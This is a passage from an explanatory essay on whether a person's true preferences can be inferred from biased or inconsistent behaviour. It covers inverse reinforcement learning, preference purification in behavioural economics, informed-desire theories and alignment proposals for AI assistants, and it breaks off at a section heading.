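Knowing exactly what someone's bias is can help an observer infer what she wants. A perfectly rational smoker who values smoking even slightly more than abstaining will smoke at every break, so her record doesn't show how much more she values it. A smoker who follows the formula for noisy rationality reveals more. If the observer knows that her β is 1, he can infer that smoking is worth 1 more to her than abstaining if she smokes at 73% of breaks, and 2 more if she smokes at 88%.

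Chan and colleagues found the same thing with systematic biases. In one simulation, drivers had to join a lane of traffic. Those who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars however much they cared about speed, so their driving gave almost no information about which of four reward functions they had. Those who planned only three steps ahead also merged there if they cared little about speed, but swerved off the road to overtake if they cared a lot. Their driving gave about half the information needed to identify the reward function.

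### When the observer assumes the wrong bias

These benefits disappear if the observer is wrong about the bias. Chan and colleagues found that treating a biased agent as noisily rational could be worse than ignoring its behaviour and keeping one's initial guess. For example, a short-sighted agent may walk to a small reward because it can't see a larger one further away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality will conclude that the agent values the larger reward little more than the smaller one. But observers who got the type of bias right often did much better, even when they were wrong about its strength.

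Two theoretical papers from 2022 examined how much such errors matter. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Joar Skalse and Alessandro Abate look for the exact conditions under which an inference remains correct despite a wrong model of behaviour. According to Schwarzer and colleagues' summary, a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward function. With enough data, assuming noisy rationality still identifies the best actions if the person takes the best action more often than any other. A smoker who wants to quit but smokes at 19 breaks out of 20 doesn't meet this condition.

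*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows that when people can choose from a continuous range of actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, an arbitrarily small error in the model of their behaviour can, in the worst case, lead to a huge error in the inferred rewards. But constructing such a case requires placing the model's errors at exactly the actions the observer happened to record, which is extremely unlikely in practice.

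They also proved a more encouraging result:

expected squared error in the rewards ≤ (2/c) × average error in the model

The average error in the model is a standard measure of how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The constant c is larger when behaviour responds more sharply to what the person wants. Halving the error in the model halves the limit on the error in the rewards.

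The result assumes, roughly, that if wanting something more makes an action less likely, wanting it even more won't make that action likely again. People could violate this condition. For example, a smoker who cares somewhat about her health may smoke less than one who doesn't care, while one who cares desperately may smoke more to calm her nerves. But simulated agents with many common biases satisfied the condition. Hong and colleagues also found that small errors in the model did little harm with data from real people playing a simple video game.

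Their result also assumes that the true model of a person, with enough data, would identify a single reward function. So a researcher who already has a nearly correct model of the smoker's biases can take reassurance from the result, but she can't use it to check whether her model is nearly correct. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) adds that no model of human behaviour will ever be completely free of error.

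### Choosing when several reward functions remain

In more recent work, researchers accept that the evidence will often fit several reward functions. Most methods pick one arbitrarily and treat it as true. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes choosing the action whose worst outcome across all the reward functions that fit is least bad.

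Suppose the smoker's friend has narrowed the possibilities to two and estimates how much worse each action would be for her than the best one.

| What he does | Loss if she wants to smoke | Loss if she wants to quit | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves her alone | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Hides her cigarettes | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| Offers to keep them for her | 1 | 3 | 3 |

He should offer to keep her cigarettes. The remaining loss of 3 measures how inadequate his evidence is for this decision. If he can't accept that much risk, he needs to learn more before acting.

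Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies to this method, which works here only because the friend has already ruled out every reward function but two. If he had to consider them all, every action would have a terrible worst case. Lazzati and Metelli narrow the possibilities by assuming, for example, that a person's behaviour falls short of the best by no more than a fixed amount. This is another normative assumption, but the method at least shows what follows from it.

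### Interventions that expose a bias

An observer can also change what happens to a person and see how she responds. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies when this reveals a bias that watching her would miss. In its model, a user repeatedly chooses between options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. The observer sees which options the user chooses but not whether they succeed.

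Suppose the smoker tries either gum or patches each day. Gum gets her through the day without a cigarette 80% of the time, and patches 40%. But she puts half of her successes down to luck and doesn't count them, so in her experience gum works 40% of the time and patches 20%. She will choose exactly as an unbiased smoker would if those were the true rates. Biechy and colleagues prove that observing such choices, however many, cannot distinguish the two smokers.

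Confirmation bias is different, because it depends on what the person already believes. A smoker who is convinced that gum works may explain away the days when it fails, and become more convinced. In the model, such a smoker can keep choosing an inferior option forever. The observer can test for this by making the favoured option fail repeatedly, perhaps by secretly replacing the gum with a nicotine-free version. An unbiased smoker will soon switch to patches, but a biased one will carry on with the gum.

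In simulations, after 16 failures in a row, a user's next choice was enough to tell the two kinds of user apart about 95% of the time. A gentler version interfered only when users picked the option themselves. It took 27 rounds but imposed fewer than ten failures on the average unbiased user. Neither version can detect the smoker who discounts her successes, because she never mistakes a failure for a success.

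Biechy and colleagues haven't tested the method on people, and they say 16 failures in a row would be far too disruptive in real use. They also think fabricating results should be strictly prohibited, which rules out the fake gum. With the smoker's consent, a friend could instead show her a truthful record of the days when gum failed, though she might explain that away too.

The theorem also applies to interventions. A complete description of the smoker's behaviour includes what she would do after 16 bad days with the gum. If she keeps choosing the gum, she may be biased, or she may just like the taste. Biechy and colleagues can exclude the second explanation only because they assume the user cares about nothing except success.

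## Removing errors to reach a person's true preferences

Behaviour alone can't show whether a choice was a mistake or what the person really wanted, so anyone who hopes to correct a person's preferences needs another way to decide what counts as a mistake. Many economists use the theory of rational choice. Some experimenters show people where their choices conflict and let them decide what to change. Some philosophers ask what a person would want if she knew more and thought more clearly.

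### Subtracting a known bias

Preference purification means reconstructing the preferences a person would have acted on if she had made no errors of reasoning. In *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) criticise the method but accept that some cases are fairly uncontroversial. In some energy markets, competing suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest. An observer can reasonably call this a mistake, because hardly anyone wants to pay more for the same thing.

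Most choices have no such obvious standard. A doctor may have to choose a treatment for an unconscious patient using only the patient's answers to an earlier survey about hypothetical treatments. In expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice under risk, a gamble's value is the sum of each outcome's utility times its probability. If the patient's answers don't fit this theory, the doctor can't infer her utilities directly from them.

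In *Making Descriptive Use of Prospect Theory to Improve the Prescriptive Use of Expected Utility*, Bleichrodt, Pinto and Wakker (2001) proposed a correction based on prospect theory, which Tversky and Daniel Kahneman developed to describe how people actually choose. In prospect theory, people can give a probability more or less weight than its size warrants and count a loss more heavily than an equal gain. Bleichrodt and his co-authors treat both tendencies as biases. They use prospect theory to work out the patient's utilities from her answers, then put those utilities into the expected utility formula with the true probabilities.

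Suppose the smoker has a chronic lung disease. In the survey, she said she would accept an operation that would either cure her or kill her only if the chance of a cure was at least 90%. Give a cure a utility of 1, death 0, and life with the disease u. Under expected utility theory, her answer means that

u = 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9

In prospect theory, she compares each outcome with her present state, so a cure is a gain of 1 − u and death is a loss of u. Suppose she gives the 90% chance of a cure a weight of 0.71 and the 10% chance of death a weight of 0.17, and counts losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. These figures are close to the estimates that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992. Her answer now means that

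0.71 × (1 − u) = 2.25 × 0.17 × u

which makes u about 0.65. If the real operation has an 80% chance of success, a doctor who uses the first figure will leave her as she is, and a doctor who uses the corrected figure will operate. Yet she said that she would refuse an operation with those odds. The second doctor is overruling her because he attributes her refusal to bias.

The best evidence for the correction comes from comparing two ways of measuring utility. In the first, which this survey used, people state the probability that would make a gamble as good as a certain outcome. In the second, the probability is fixed, and people state the certain outcome that would be as good as the gamble. Under expected utility theory, both methods should give the same utilities, but in practice the results differ. In an experiment by Bleichrodt and colleagues, the correction removed the discrepancy.

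This shows that the corrected utilities summarise people's answers more consistently, but not that the weights are errors. A more accurate description of how people choose should bring the two methods into line either way. The smoker might understand the odds perfectly and still think that a risk of death deserves more weight than the formula gives it. Bleichrodt and colleagues recommend their correction only when nobody can go through the inconsistencies with the patient in person.

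### Where the error is supposed to be

Infante and colleagues test the method on a puzzle by the economist Maurice Allais, in which people choose between gambles 1 and 2, and then between gambles 3 and 4.

| Gamble | Chance of $2,500,000 | Chance of $500,000 | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| 3 | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| 4 | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, but gamble 4 to gamble 3. Expected utility theory rules out this combination. Let u be the utility of $500,000, on a scale where the largest prize has a utility of 1 and winning nothing has a utility of 0. Preferring gamble 1 means that u is greater than 0.1 + 0.89u, so u must be more than 10/11. Preferring gamble 4 means that 0.1 is greater than 0.11u, so u must be less than 10/11.

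Prospect theory can explain the choices because it can give more weight to the step from a 99% chance of winning to certainty than to the step from 10% to 11%. The correction gives the two steps equal weight, so it must reverse one of the two preferences. The estimate of u determines which one.

Infante and colleagues ask what mistake this is supposed to correct. Someone who thought a 1% chance was a 5% chance would be mistaken, but the experimenter has told these people the probabilities, and they would repeat them correctly if asked. Their choices resemble those of someone calculating expected utilities from false probabilities, but there is no evidence that they calculate expected utilities at all. The correction also depends on expected utility theory being the right standard, which some philosophers, including Lara Buchak, deny.

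### The inner rational agent

According to Infante and colleagues, economists who purify preferences treat a person as if she had a rational agent inside her, surrounded by a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. Removing the effects of the shell would then reveal what the inner agent wants. They don't claim that anyone believes this literally, but they object that purification assumes people can form consistent preferences through error-free reasoning, and that psychology gives no reason to think they can.

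Even when two choices clearly conflict, it is often hard to tell which is wrong. In an experiment that Kahneman and two colleagues published in 1990, students who had just received a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it. Others, who could choose between a mug and money, valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Both groups were deciding whether to leave with a mug or with money, so the gap looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low.

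Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised "nudging" people towards better choices, describe bad decisions as ones people wouldn't have made with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante and colleagues apply this to Joe, who chooses cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. They imagine SuperReasoner, who shares Joe's feelings but has everything on Thaler and Sunstein's list. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and what the fruit would do for his health, but this may not settle how much pleasure is worth how much health. If it doesn't, he could follow his inclination and take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making any error in reasoning.

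We would learn nothing about Joe from an arbitrary ranking that SuperReasoner, an imaginary person, made up just to satisfy a theory that a fully rational person must have one.

Hausman, who had earlier urged economists to give up revealed preference, denies that purification needs an inner agent. In his version of the story, Joe cares about his health and appearance and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. Hausman thinks these ordinary facts are enough to show that Joe would prefer fruit if he made no mistake.

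Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *'On the Econ within'*, reply by adding to the story. Joe also values small pleasures and thinks a person can stick too slavishly to resolutions. At the counter, faced with the cake, he decides that this is a time to be spontaneous. Later, seeing his waistline in a mirror, he regrets eating the cake. But if he had brought too little money for it, he might have stood at the counter regretting that he had to eat fruit. Joe could be asked which situation brings out his true self, but his answer may also depend on where he is at the time.

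The reply works against anyone who relies on a single moment of regret, but it is less convincing if Joe nearly always regrets the same choice. If he regrets the cake at the mirror, at his desk and the next morning, and almost never regrets the fruit, an observer has good evidence of what matters to him. *Value Commitment, Resolute Choice, and the Normative Foundations of Behavioural Welfare Economics* makes a related proposal, which is to rely on choices that fit a plan based on a stable commitment to something the person values. It accepts that this won't cover every choice. A Joe who is equally committed to health and spontaneity would still be a hard case.

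The two sides also describe different failures. If Joe thinks at the counter that fruit would be better and takes the cake anyway, he is akratic. The case for purification is strongest here, because Joe already holds the judgement that the observer wants to respect. In Infante and colleagues' version, he thinks at the counter that the cake is better, so he has changed his mind.

Hausman also suggested finding out what people prefer in settings free of bias. Infante and colleagues object that such settings are hard to identify. For example, many people choose one option over another when offered both, but the same people may put a higher price on the option they rejected when asked how much money each is worth. Neither method is obviously biased, so it is unclear which one reveals the true preference.

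### The nearest consistent preferences

A defender of purification can define purified preferences without assuming an inner agent, as the preferences a person would have if her attitudes were changed as little as possible to make them fit together. Philosophers call this kind of fit structural rationality. It depends only on how a person's beliefs, intentions and preferences relate to one another, not on how she arrived at them, so the definition makes no claim about hidden processes in her mind.

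Suppose Joe intends to stay healthy, believes that this requires choosing fruit, and intends to choose cake. We could make these attitudes consistent by replacing his intention to choose cake with an intention to choose fruit, or by dropping his intention to stay healthy. Each takes one change, so we can't choose between them using the rule of making as few changes as possible. A defender might sensibly break the tie by pointing out that health is usually good for people, but then Joe's own attitudes no longer determine the answer.

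In *The precision fallacy*, Thoma (2026) finds this the more plausible way to understand purification, but argues that it often fails even if expected utility theory is the right standard. In one of her examples, a woman chooses between three flats.

| Flat | Commute | Distance from nature |
|---|---|---|
| Small | Medium | Close |
| Medium-sized | Short | Far |
| Large | Long | Medium |

A woman comparing three flats in pairs prefers whichever flat has more advantages. So she prefers the medium-sized flat to the small one for its size and commute, and the large flat to the medium-sized one for its size and distance from nature. But she prefers the small flat to the large one for its commute and distance from nature. Reversing any one of these preferences would break the cycle, but each reversal would rank a different flat first.

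Thoma grants that rationality requires the woman to settle on a consistent ranking, but the woman may not yet have one for an economist to find. If she has never decided how much commuting she would accept for an extra room, nothing in her attitudes determines which preference to reverse. Until she decides, it may be indeterminate which flat is best for her. Thoma uses the term "precision fallacy" for inferring, from the fact that people ought to have precise preferences, that economists can measure their welfare precisely.

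The same problem affects Allais's gambles. A person with the usual preferences could become consistent by taking more risk in the first choice or less in the second, and may have no settled attitude to risk that favours either change. According to Thoma, economists who use prospect theory to remove bias end up imposing risk neutrality on people, and discussions of nudging tend to presume that people really prefer the healthier option. In both cases, economists use their own values to decide what the person's values leave open. Thoma recommends either accepting incomplete rankings, as Bernheim and Rangel do, or bringing in other values openly and under democratic control.

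Her argument doesn't apply to every inconsistency. The customer who picks the wrong energy tariff can still be corrected, because that customer's wish to save money is clear enough. But purification is least able to resolve the cycles that seem most reasonable, such as Fred's cycle of lunches.

*Preference purification in behavioural welfare economics* describes a conflict between two assumptions. If Joe's choices depend on how the cafeteria displays the food, an economist can't assume both that each choice shows what is best for him and that what is best for him doesn't depend on the display. Purification keeps the second assumption and drops the first. The paper argues that this has only limited justification when behaviour itself depends on context. It presents this as an impossibility result, but concludes more cautiously that a general method of inferring true preferences from incoherent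 ones "might be impossible".

Self-deception is harder still to correct with this method, because an economist has to know roughly how large a bias is to subtract it. Decades of experiments with gambles provide estimates of how people weigh probabilities, but the smoker's friend has no such estimate of how much the smoker's wish to see herself as a quitter distorts what she tells him. The self-image experiments described earlier measured differences between groups, so they can't be used to correct for one person's bias.

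The doctor still has to decide whether to operate on the unconscious smoker. Infante and colleagues would let him use the corrected utilities as long as he doesn't claim to have discovered her true preferences. They compare this to a model of unemployment in which every job seeker has one home. Some real job seekers have two homes or none, so economists have to classify them somewhat arbitrarily, but nobody thinks this reveals where they truly live. Bleichrodt and colleagues sometimes defend their method in a similar way, as the best available for "quick and dirty data".

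### Letting people correct themselves

If the smoker were conscious, the doctor could show her what her answers implied and ask whether she wanted to change them. The main attraction of reconsideration is that she would decide for herself what counted as a mistake.

A famous early case involved the statistician Leonard Savage, who had set out axioms for expected utility theory. When Savage first saw Allais's gambles, he chose 1 and 4, as many people do, and so broke his own axioms. He then imagined that each gamble depended on a draw from 100 numbered tickets.

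| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under gambles 1 and 2, and the same under gambles 3 and 4, so Savage concluded that they should not affect either choice. Without them, gamble 1 is identical to gamble 3, and gamble 2 to gamble 4. He then asked himself whether he would exchange a certain $500,000 for a 10-in-11 chance of $2,500,000. He found that he wouldn't, and changed his second choice from gamble 4 to gamble 3. He thought he had corrected an error, though he admitted that his original choices still attracted him.

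Infante and colleagues note that Savage settled the conflict by introducing a third choice and trusting it more than the other two. They don't object to this, but they see no reason to think it led to the only correct answer. He could have started from his attraction to gamble 4 and asked whether his preference for gamble 1 was just a fondness for certainty. He also had a theory to defend, and wrote that he would find it intolerable to keep preferences that conflicted with it.

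Most people have no such theory. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people Allais's problem, showed them written arguments for and against the principle behind Savage's reasoning, and let them choose again. Most of those who had violated the principle did so again. If their first choices had been simple slips, a clear explanation should have led more of them to change their answers.

Later experiments found people more willing to revise their choices. Kirby Nielsen and John Rehbeck, in *When Choices Are Mistakes* (2022), first asked people which general principles, such as transitivity, they wanted their choices between lotteries to follow, and then had them choose between lotteries. When a choice broke a principle that someone had selected, the researchers pointed out the conflict and let the person change the choice, drop the principle or leave both as they were. Many people wanted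 to follow the principles, and they were more likely to change their choices than to drop a principle. Daniel Benjamin, Mark Fontana and Miles Kimball, in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (2020), asked about 600 Cornell students to make hypothetical investments for retirement. They then broke each inconsistency in a student's choices into small steps and confronted the student with it. The revised choices were more consistent with almost all the axioms of expected utility theory.

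The different methods may partly explain the different results. Slovic and Tversky gave participants arguments on both sides, so they could find a respectable reason to keep either answer. In the later experiments, researchers pointed out a conflict and offered a chance to remove it. A participant might take this as a hint that she had done something wrong and change her answer to please the researcher.

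Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered people principles that contradicted the standard ones. People selected these much less often, so they weren't simply agreeing to whatever the researchers offered. Researchers could also ask people to reconsider pairs of choices that don't conflict. If people changed those as often as they changed conflicting choices, their revisions would reveal little about their preferences.

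Which of two conflicting choices a person revises is also informative. Pressure to be consistent could explain why she changes one of them, but it doesn't so easily explain why she changes that one rather than the other. If people who have chosen gambles 1 and 4 nearly always give up the same one, whichever they see first, that is some evidence of what they prefer. But if the choice they give up depends on the order in which they see the gambles, the researcher has probably helped to create the preference he is recording.

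Asking people to reconsider their choices is well suited to preference cycles. Tversky's participants didn't think they had any, so an experimenter could show them their cycles and ask which choice they wanted to take back. Fred, whose lunches formed a cycle, could look at his choices and change none of them. The observer would then know that Fred stands by his cycle, which the choices alone couldn't have shown. The self-torturer would probably insist on keeping her preference for no pain over agony, but she might still not be able to say where on the dial she should have stopped.

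An akratic smoker can see the conflict without help. She already thinks she shouldn't smoke, so she will readily revise her answers on paper and then keep smoking. Her revision is useful evidence of her judgement, but it can't show that her judgement is sound. Emily, the unhappy chemistry student, for example, reconsidered her PhD many times and always found a reason to continue.

Asking a smoker who deceives herself to reconsider may leave her more confused. If her friend shows her the unopened nicotine gum, the easiest way for her to reconcile her words and actions is to say that she has been waiting for a quieter month, which makes her account of herself consistent but still wrong.

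### What a better-informed self would want

People can correct only the mistakes they can recognise, so some philosophers ask what a person would want without her present ignorance or confusion. Thoma notes that her own picture of purification resembles these philosophers' theories, although economists who purify preferences usually try to correct only how people pursue their goals.

Richard Brandt proposed a test for individual desires in 1979. He considered a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to all the relevant information, a process he called cognitive psychotherapy. The smoker's desire for cigarettes would fail the test if it faded whenever she clearly pictured what they were doing to her lungs. Her wish to quit would also fail if it disappeared once she understood how little she would enjoy the years after quitting.

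But what a fully informed person would want for herself may not suit someone who is less informed. A smoker might need a book about lung disease, for example, that her fully informed self would have no use for. In 1986, Peter Railton proposed that we ask instead what the informed self would want her actual self to want. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and longs for a glass of milk because it reminds him of home. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids. David Lewis similarly argued that something is a value if we would desire to desire it after imagining it as fully as possible.

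Railton's proposal deals well with akrasia. The informed adviser isn't having a craving, and she knows how the actual smoker behaves during one. Cutting down gradually might be best for someone with perfect self-control, but the adviser could see that the smoker would never manage it and tell her to keep no cigarettes in the house.

In theory, this approach also removes self-deception completely, because a fully informed person would know her own motives. In practice, the smoker's friend can't consult the informed version of her. He has to guess what she would say from evidence that the actual smoker has already distorted. Armstrong and Mindermann's problem also returns, because he can't imagine the smoker without her errors until he knows which parts of her are errors.

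David Sobel argued in 1994 that no one could have all the information these theories require. To compare two lives fairly, the adviser would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some experiences depend on not knowing about others. Sobel's example is the life of an Amish person who has no idea what the rest of society offers. Someone who remembers living in a modern city can't know first-hand what that ignorance is like. The adviser could perhaps live one life, forget it, and then live the other, but she would still have to compare them afterwards, when she could no longer see either from the inside. The smoker's adviser would have similar trouble comparing a worried smoker's life with that of a contented one who never thinks about cancer.

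Connie Rosati added in 1995 that acquiring so much information could change a person into someone whose advice she has no reason to follow. How people respond to information depends on their character. If the adviser keeps the smoker's impatience and dread of illness, these traits may prevent her from appreciating some of what she learns. If she loses them, her tastes and loyalties may change too, and the smoker could reasonably ask why the wishes of someone so different should count as her own.

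Fumagalli's *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare* (2025) defends theories of this kind against several objections, including the one about inner rational agents. Even if the defence succeeds, it might not help the smoker's friend, because the smoker's good could consist in what she would want with full information even if nobody can find out what that is.

A person may also reach different conclusions depending on which desire they consider first. Suppose the smoker wants to be rid of her craving but also wishes she cared less about her doctor's opinion. If she thinks about the craving first, she may decide that it gives her no reason to smoke, and resolve to quit. If she thinks about the doctor first, she may decide to stop seeking his approval and then find that she no longer much wants to quit. She could reason carefully and use the same information in both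 cases.

A preference cycle has the same effect. If the smoker with a cycle reflects by comparing her three options two at a time, she will end up with whichever she considers last, just as Fred would with his lunches. More information might remove her cycle, for example by showing her that cutting down never works for people like her. But it wouldn't help Fred, who already knows everything relevant about his three lunches.

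In 2004, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a version of this idea for a very powerful AI system. He suggested that the system should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wish they were. He illustrated the basic idea with two boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A man asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but it is in box B. He wants box A in the sense that he would choose it, but he also wants box B in the sense that it holds the diamond he is after.

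Yudkowsky expected that extrapolation would often be less straightforward. He distinguished three problems: extrapolation could lead to many different results, a person's wishes could contradict one another, and the result could be so far from her present views that she would struggle to understand it. He wanted the system to act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. If the smoker's reflection could lead her to any of three conclusions, the system should not push her towards one of them. This caution limits the harm the system could do, but it leaves her friend without an answer in the cases where one is most needed.

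Smaller corrections are easier to justify because the friend can test them. If the man with the boxes learns where the diamond is, he will ask for box B. If the smoker thinks it's too late for quitting to do her any good, her friend can show her the evidence that it would and see whether she changes her mind. He can't test a claim about what she would want after a thousand years of reflection. The further his corrections go beyond what she could come to accept herself, the more he has to rely on his own view of what is good for her.

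## Proposals that do without a single true preference

The smoker's friend has been looking for a true preference ranking that her mistakes obscure. Some economists, philosophers and AI researchers think he should stop, because she may not have one. They disagree about what he should do for her instead.

### Valuing options whatever a person chooses

Robert Sugden, one of the critics of the inner rational agent, thinks economists should ask how much freedom a person has to choose instead of which option is best for her. His paper *The Opportunity Criterion* (2004) introduced a standard under which a person is better off whenever she gains options without losing any, however inconsistently she chooses among them.

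In *Taking unconsidered preferences seriously*, Sugden (2005) describes going into a shop for a newspaper on a hot day and seeing chilled cans of sweet drinks. He is thirsty but dislikes sweetness, hesitates, and buys one. If the cans had been on a lower shelf, he would have left without one. He has no settled preference for the drink, but on reflection he still values having been able to buy it.

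His main example is a man who can buy a lottery ticket with a 1% chance of winning £1,000 for £11, and can later sell it back for £9. He prefers the ticket to £11 when he is unhappy, but prefers £9 to the ticket when he is happy. If he buys it when unhappy and sells it when happy, he loses £2 and gets nothing in return.

It seems he would be better off if someone stopped him from buying or from selling. His unhappy self would like a ban on selling, and his happy self would like a ban on buying. If an economist takes a weighted average of the two selves' interests, one of the bans always ranks best.

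Sugden answers that the man is whoever acts at each moment, not a group of separate selves. He bought when he wanted to buy, and later sold when he wanted to sell. He can accept both actions as his own, and take responsibility for the £2, without claiming that either mood showed his real attitude to risk.

Sugden counts one set of options as at least as good as another if, for every option in the second set, the first contains one that the man would rank at least as high in every mood. Before he buys the ticket, the option to throw away £2 adds nothing, because he would always rather keep the money. Once he has the ticket, the option to sell it at a £2 loss adds something, because he would take it in a happy mood. A ban on selling would therefore deprive him of a valuable option.

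*The Opportunity Criterion* applies the same standard to whole markets. It models traders who compete to profit from people with inconsistent preferences, and finds that the resulting economy meets the standard. On this view, money pumps may do no harm overall with enough competition.

A friend who followed Sugden would make sure the smoker could get cigarettes, patches and a place on a quitting course. He wouldn't hide her cigarettes, and he wouldn't need to know which option she really wanted. If she paid for the course on Monday and bought cigarettes on Tuesday, he would treat both as her own decisions.

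### Options a person would rather not have

An akratic smoker might reply that she would be better off if the shop had no cigarettes. The people who set limits on their own phones also wanted fewer options. But Sugden's criterion never counts a restriction as a benefit to the person restricted, so it gives no value to the chance to restrict oneself. Christian Schubert, in *Opportunity and Preference Learning* (2015), objects that Sugden's ideal of a "responsible person", who rejects all self-constraint, is hardly a convincing role model.

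In a reply also titled *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, Sugden accepts that some people would choose enforced limits on harmful and addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them. But he considers them exceptions, because he thinks people far more often choose inconsistently without wanting anyone to stop them.

He adds that he designed the criterion for public policy. The smoker may lock up her own cigarettes, but the policy question is whether the law should hold her today to a limit she asked for yesterday. A market may not hold her to it, because if one firm sells her a locked box, another can sell her a way to open it. Sugden observes in *Paternalism and entrepreneurship* that entrepreneurs don't respond to the preferences people have as planners. Binding her may therefore require banning purchases she would willingly make.

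Sugden may be right that such cases are rare in ordinary shopping, but the akratic smoker is one of them. In his 2005 paper he suggests that economists could treat an impulse a person disowns as the act of an alien self. This might allow a friend to hide the cigarettes of Frankfurt's unwilling addict. But the friend would first have to know which impulses the addict disowns, and the criterion was supposed to make that kind of question unnecessary.

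### Ranking only some of the options

Thoma (2020), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, agrees with Sugden that people don't generally have complete, consistent preferences underneath their mistakes. But she thinks this doesn't justify ranking only sets of options rather than the options themselves.

In her account, people often form preferences on the spot from more basic desires, such as a smoker's desires for pleasure and for health. One option is better for the smoker than another if it serves those desires better overall. This justifies Bernheim and Rangel's cautious rule without assuming an inner rational agent. If the smoker's choices always favour one option over another, that suggests the option serves the smoker's desires better however they are weighed. If the choices conflict, each may reflect a permissible weighing of those desires, so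 the rule is right to leave the pair unranked.

Thoma's approach therefore still lets the smoker's friend conclude that the smoker would be worse off smoking twice as much, whereas Sugden's criterion doesn't compare single options. But Thoma's approach is less useful for akrasia, because it sets aside only choices that rest on a clear misunderstanding. A smoker who gives in to craving needn't misunderstand anything about cigarettes, so the approach would treat her lapse as one permissible weighing of her desires, even though she thinks it was the wrong one.

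Thoma raises a different doubt about her own proposal. An economist who overrules mistaken choices is still being paternalistic, even if only about the means to a person's ends. Someone who wouldn't intervene when people are wrong about what is good for them may see no reason to intervene when they are wrong about how to get it.

### Looking at a choice from several contexts

Other critics think Sugden pays too little attention to how people come to want things. *Taking psychology seriously* calls his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2023), in *The view from Manywhere*, share Sugden's reluctance to let economists decide what is good for people, but point out that someone may object to an influence on her choices once she discovers it.

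"The View from Manywhere" describes a man who often has lunch at a restaurant with excellent, oversized desserts. Dessert makes him sleepy in the afternoon, and whether he orders one depends on his mood and what is on display. An economist who decides that he really prefers to skip it takes what the paper calls the view from nowhere. Sugden takes the view from somewhere, the man's own view at the moment of ordering. In the view from manywhere, the man at lunch and the man back at his desk are both him, and neither automatically has the final say. What matters is that he can imagine the choice from both positions and settle it himself.

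Let M be the set of features that influence his choice, and K the set of features he knows about. One situation is better than another if he is subject to fewer unknown influences:

M \ K ⊂ M′ \ K′

Here M \ K contains everything in M that is not in K, the primes refer to the worse situation, and ⊂ means that the first set is contained in the second and smaller than it. Suppose the size of a cake and its position at the front of the buffet both influence a person, but he has noticed only the size. Telling him about the position improves his situation, whether he eats more cake or less. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev even think it better for a person to smoke, knowing why and being content with the reasons, than to live more healthily without knowing why.

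The smoker's friend has less to do under this proposal than under preference purification. He has to find out what influences her, which he can do partly by experiment, but he doesn't have to decide which of those influences are legitimate. If she smokes less when a certain colleague is away, he can tell her so and let her decide what to do about it.

The criterion can't compare situations unless one set of unknown influences contains the other. For example, it can't choose between a campaign that explains how addictive sugar is and one that explains how advertisers sell it. It also gives little help to an akratic smoker, who already knows that craving is moving her. It can help a self-deceiving smoker more, because she hasn't noticed that her wish to see herself as a quitter is influencing her. But her friend may find it hard to make her aware of that influence.

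### What a good assistant would do

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) apply similar doubts to the design of AI systems. They suggest modelling a decision in three stages. A person evaluates the options by several values, such as health and companionship, then weighs those values against each other as far as she can, and then acts. The weighing produces her preferences, which can differ between contexts and may be incomplete. For example, someone choosing between a democracy where she risks poverty and a secure life without political freedom may find neither better, without finding them equal, and a single utility function can't represent this.

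Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward functions for narrow tasks such as buying groceries, where people can usually weigh quality against cost. A general assistant that serves someone for years is different because that person's preferences will change, sometimes in response to an addictive environment. If the assistant pursues the person's current preferences, it may end up manipulating those preferences.

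Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant should follow the norms of a good assistant, which society would have to settle collectively. They suggest that it should remain uncertain about what a person wants and shouldn't pretend to know the answer to a hard choice. It should respect the person's values, which can take priority over an immediate request, and consider other people too. Developers could train it on people's judgements about good assistance. According to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, this already roughly happens when annotators compare a language model's answers, because they usually judge which answer is more helpful or harmless, not which one they would like for themselves.

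Suppose the smoker told her assistant last week that she wanted to quit, and now asks it to order cigarettes. It might remind her of what she said and place the order if she still wanted it. If she asked whether to quit, it would give her the facts and leave the decision to her.

It is hard to know when a value should take priority over a request. If Emily, the unhappy chemistry student, had asked for help leaving her programme, an assistant that put her long-held ambition first would have urged her to stay. To do better, it would have had to trust her behaviour over her stated values.

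### Separating values from cravings

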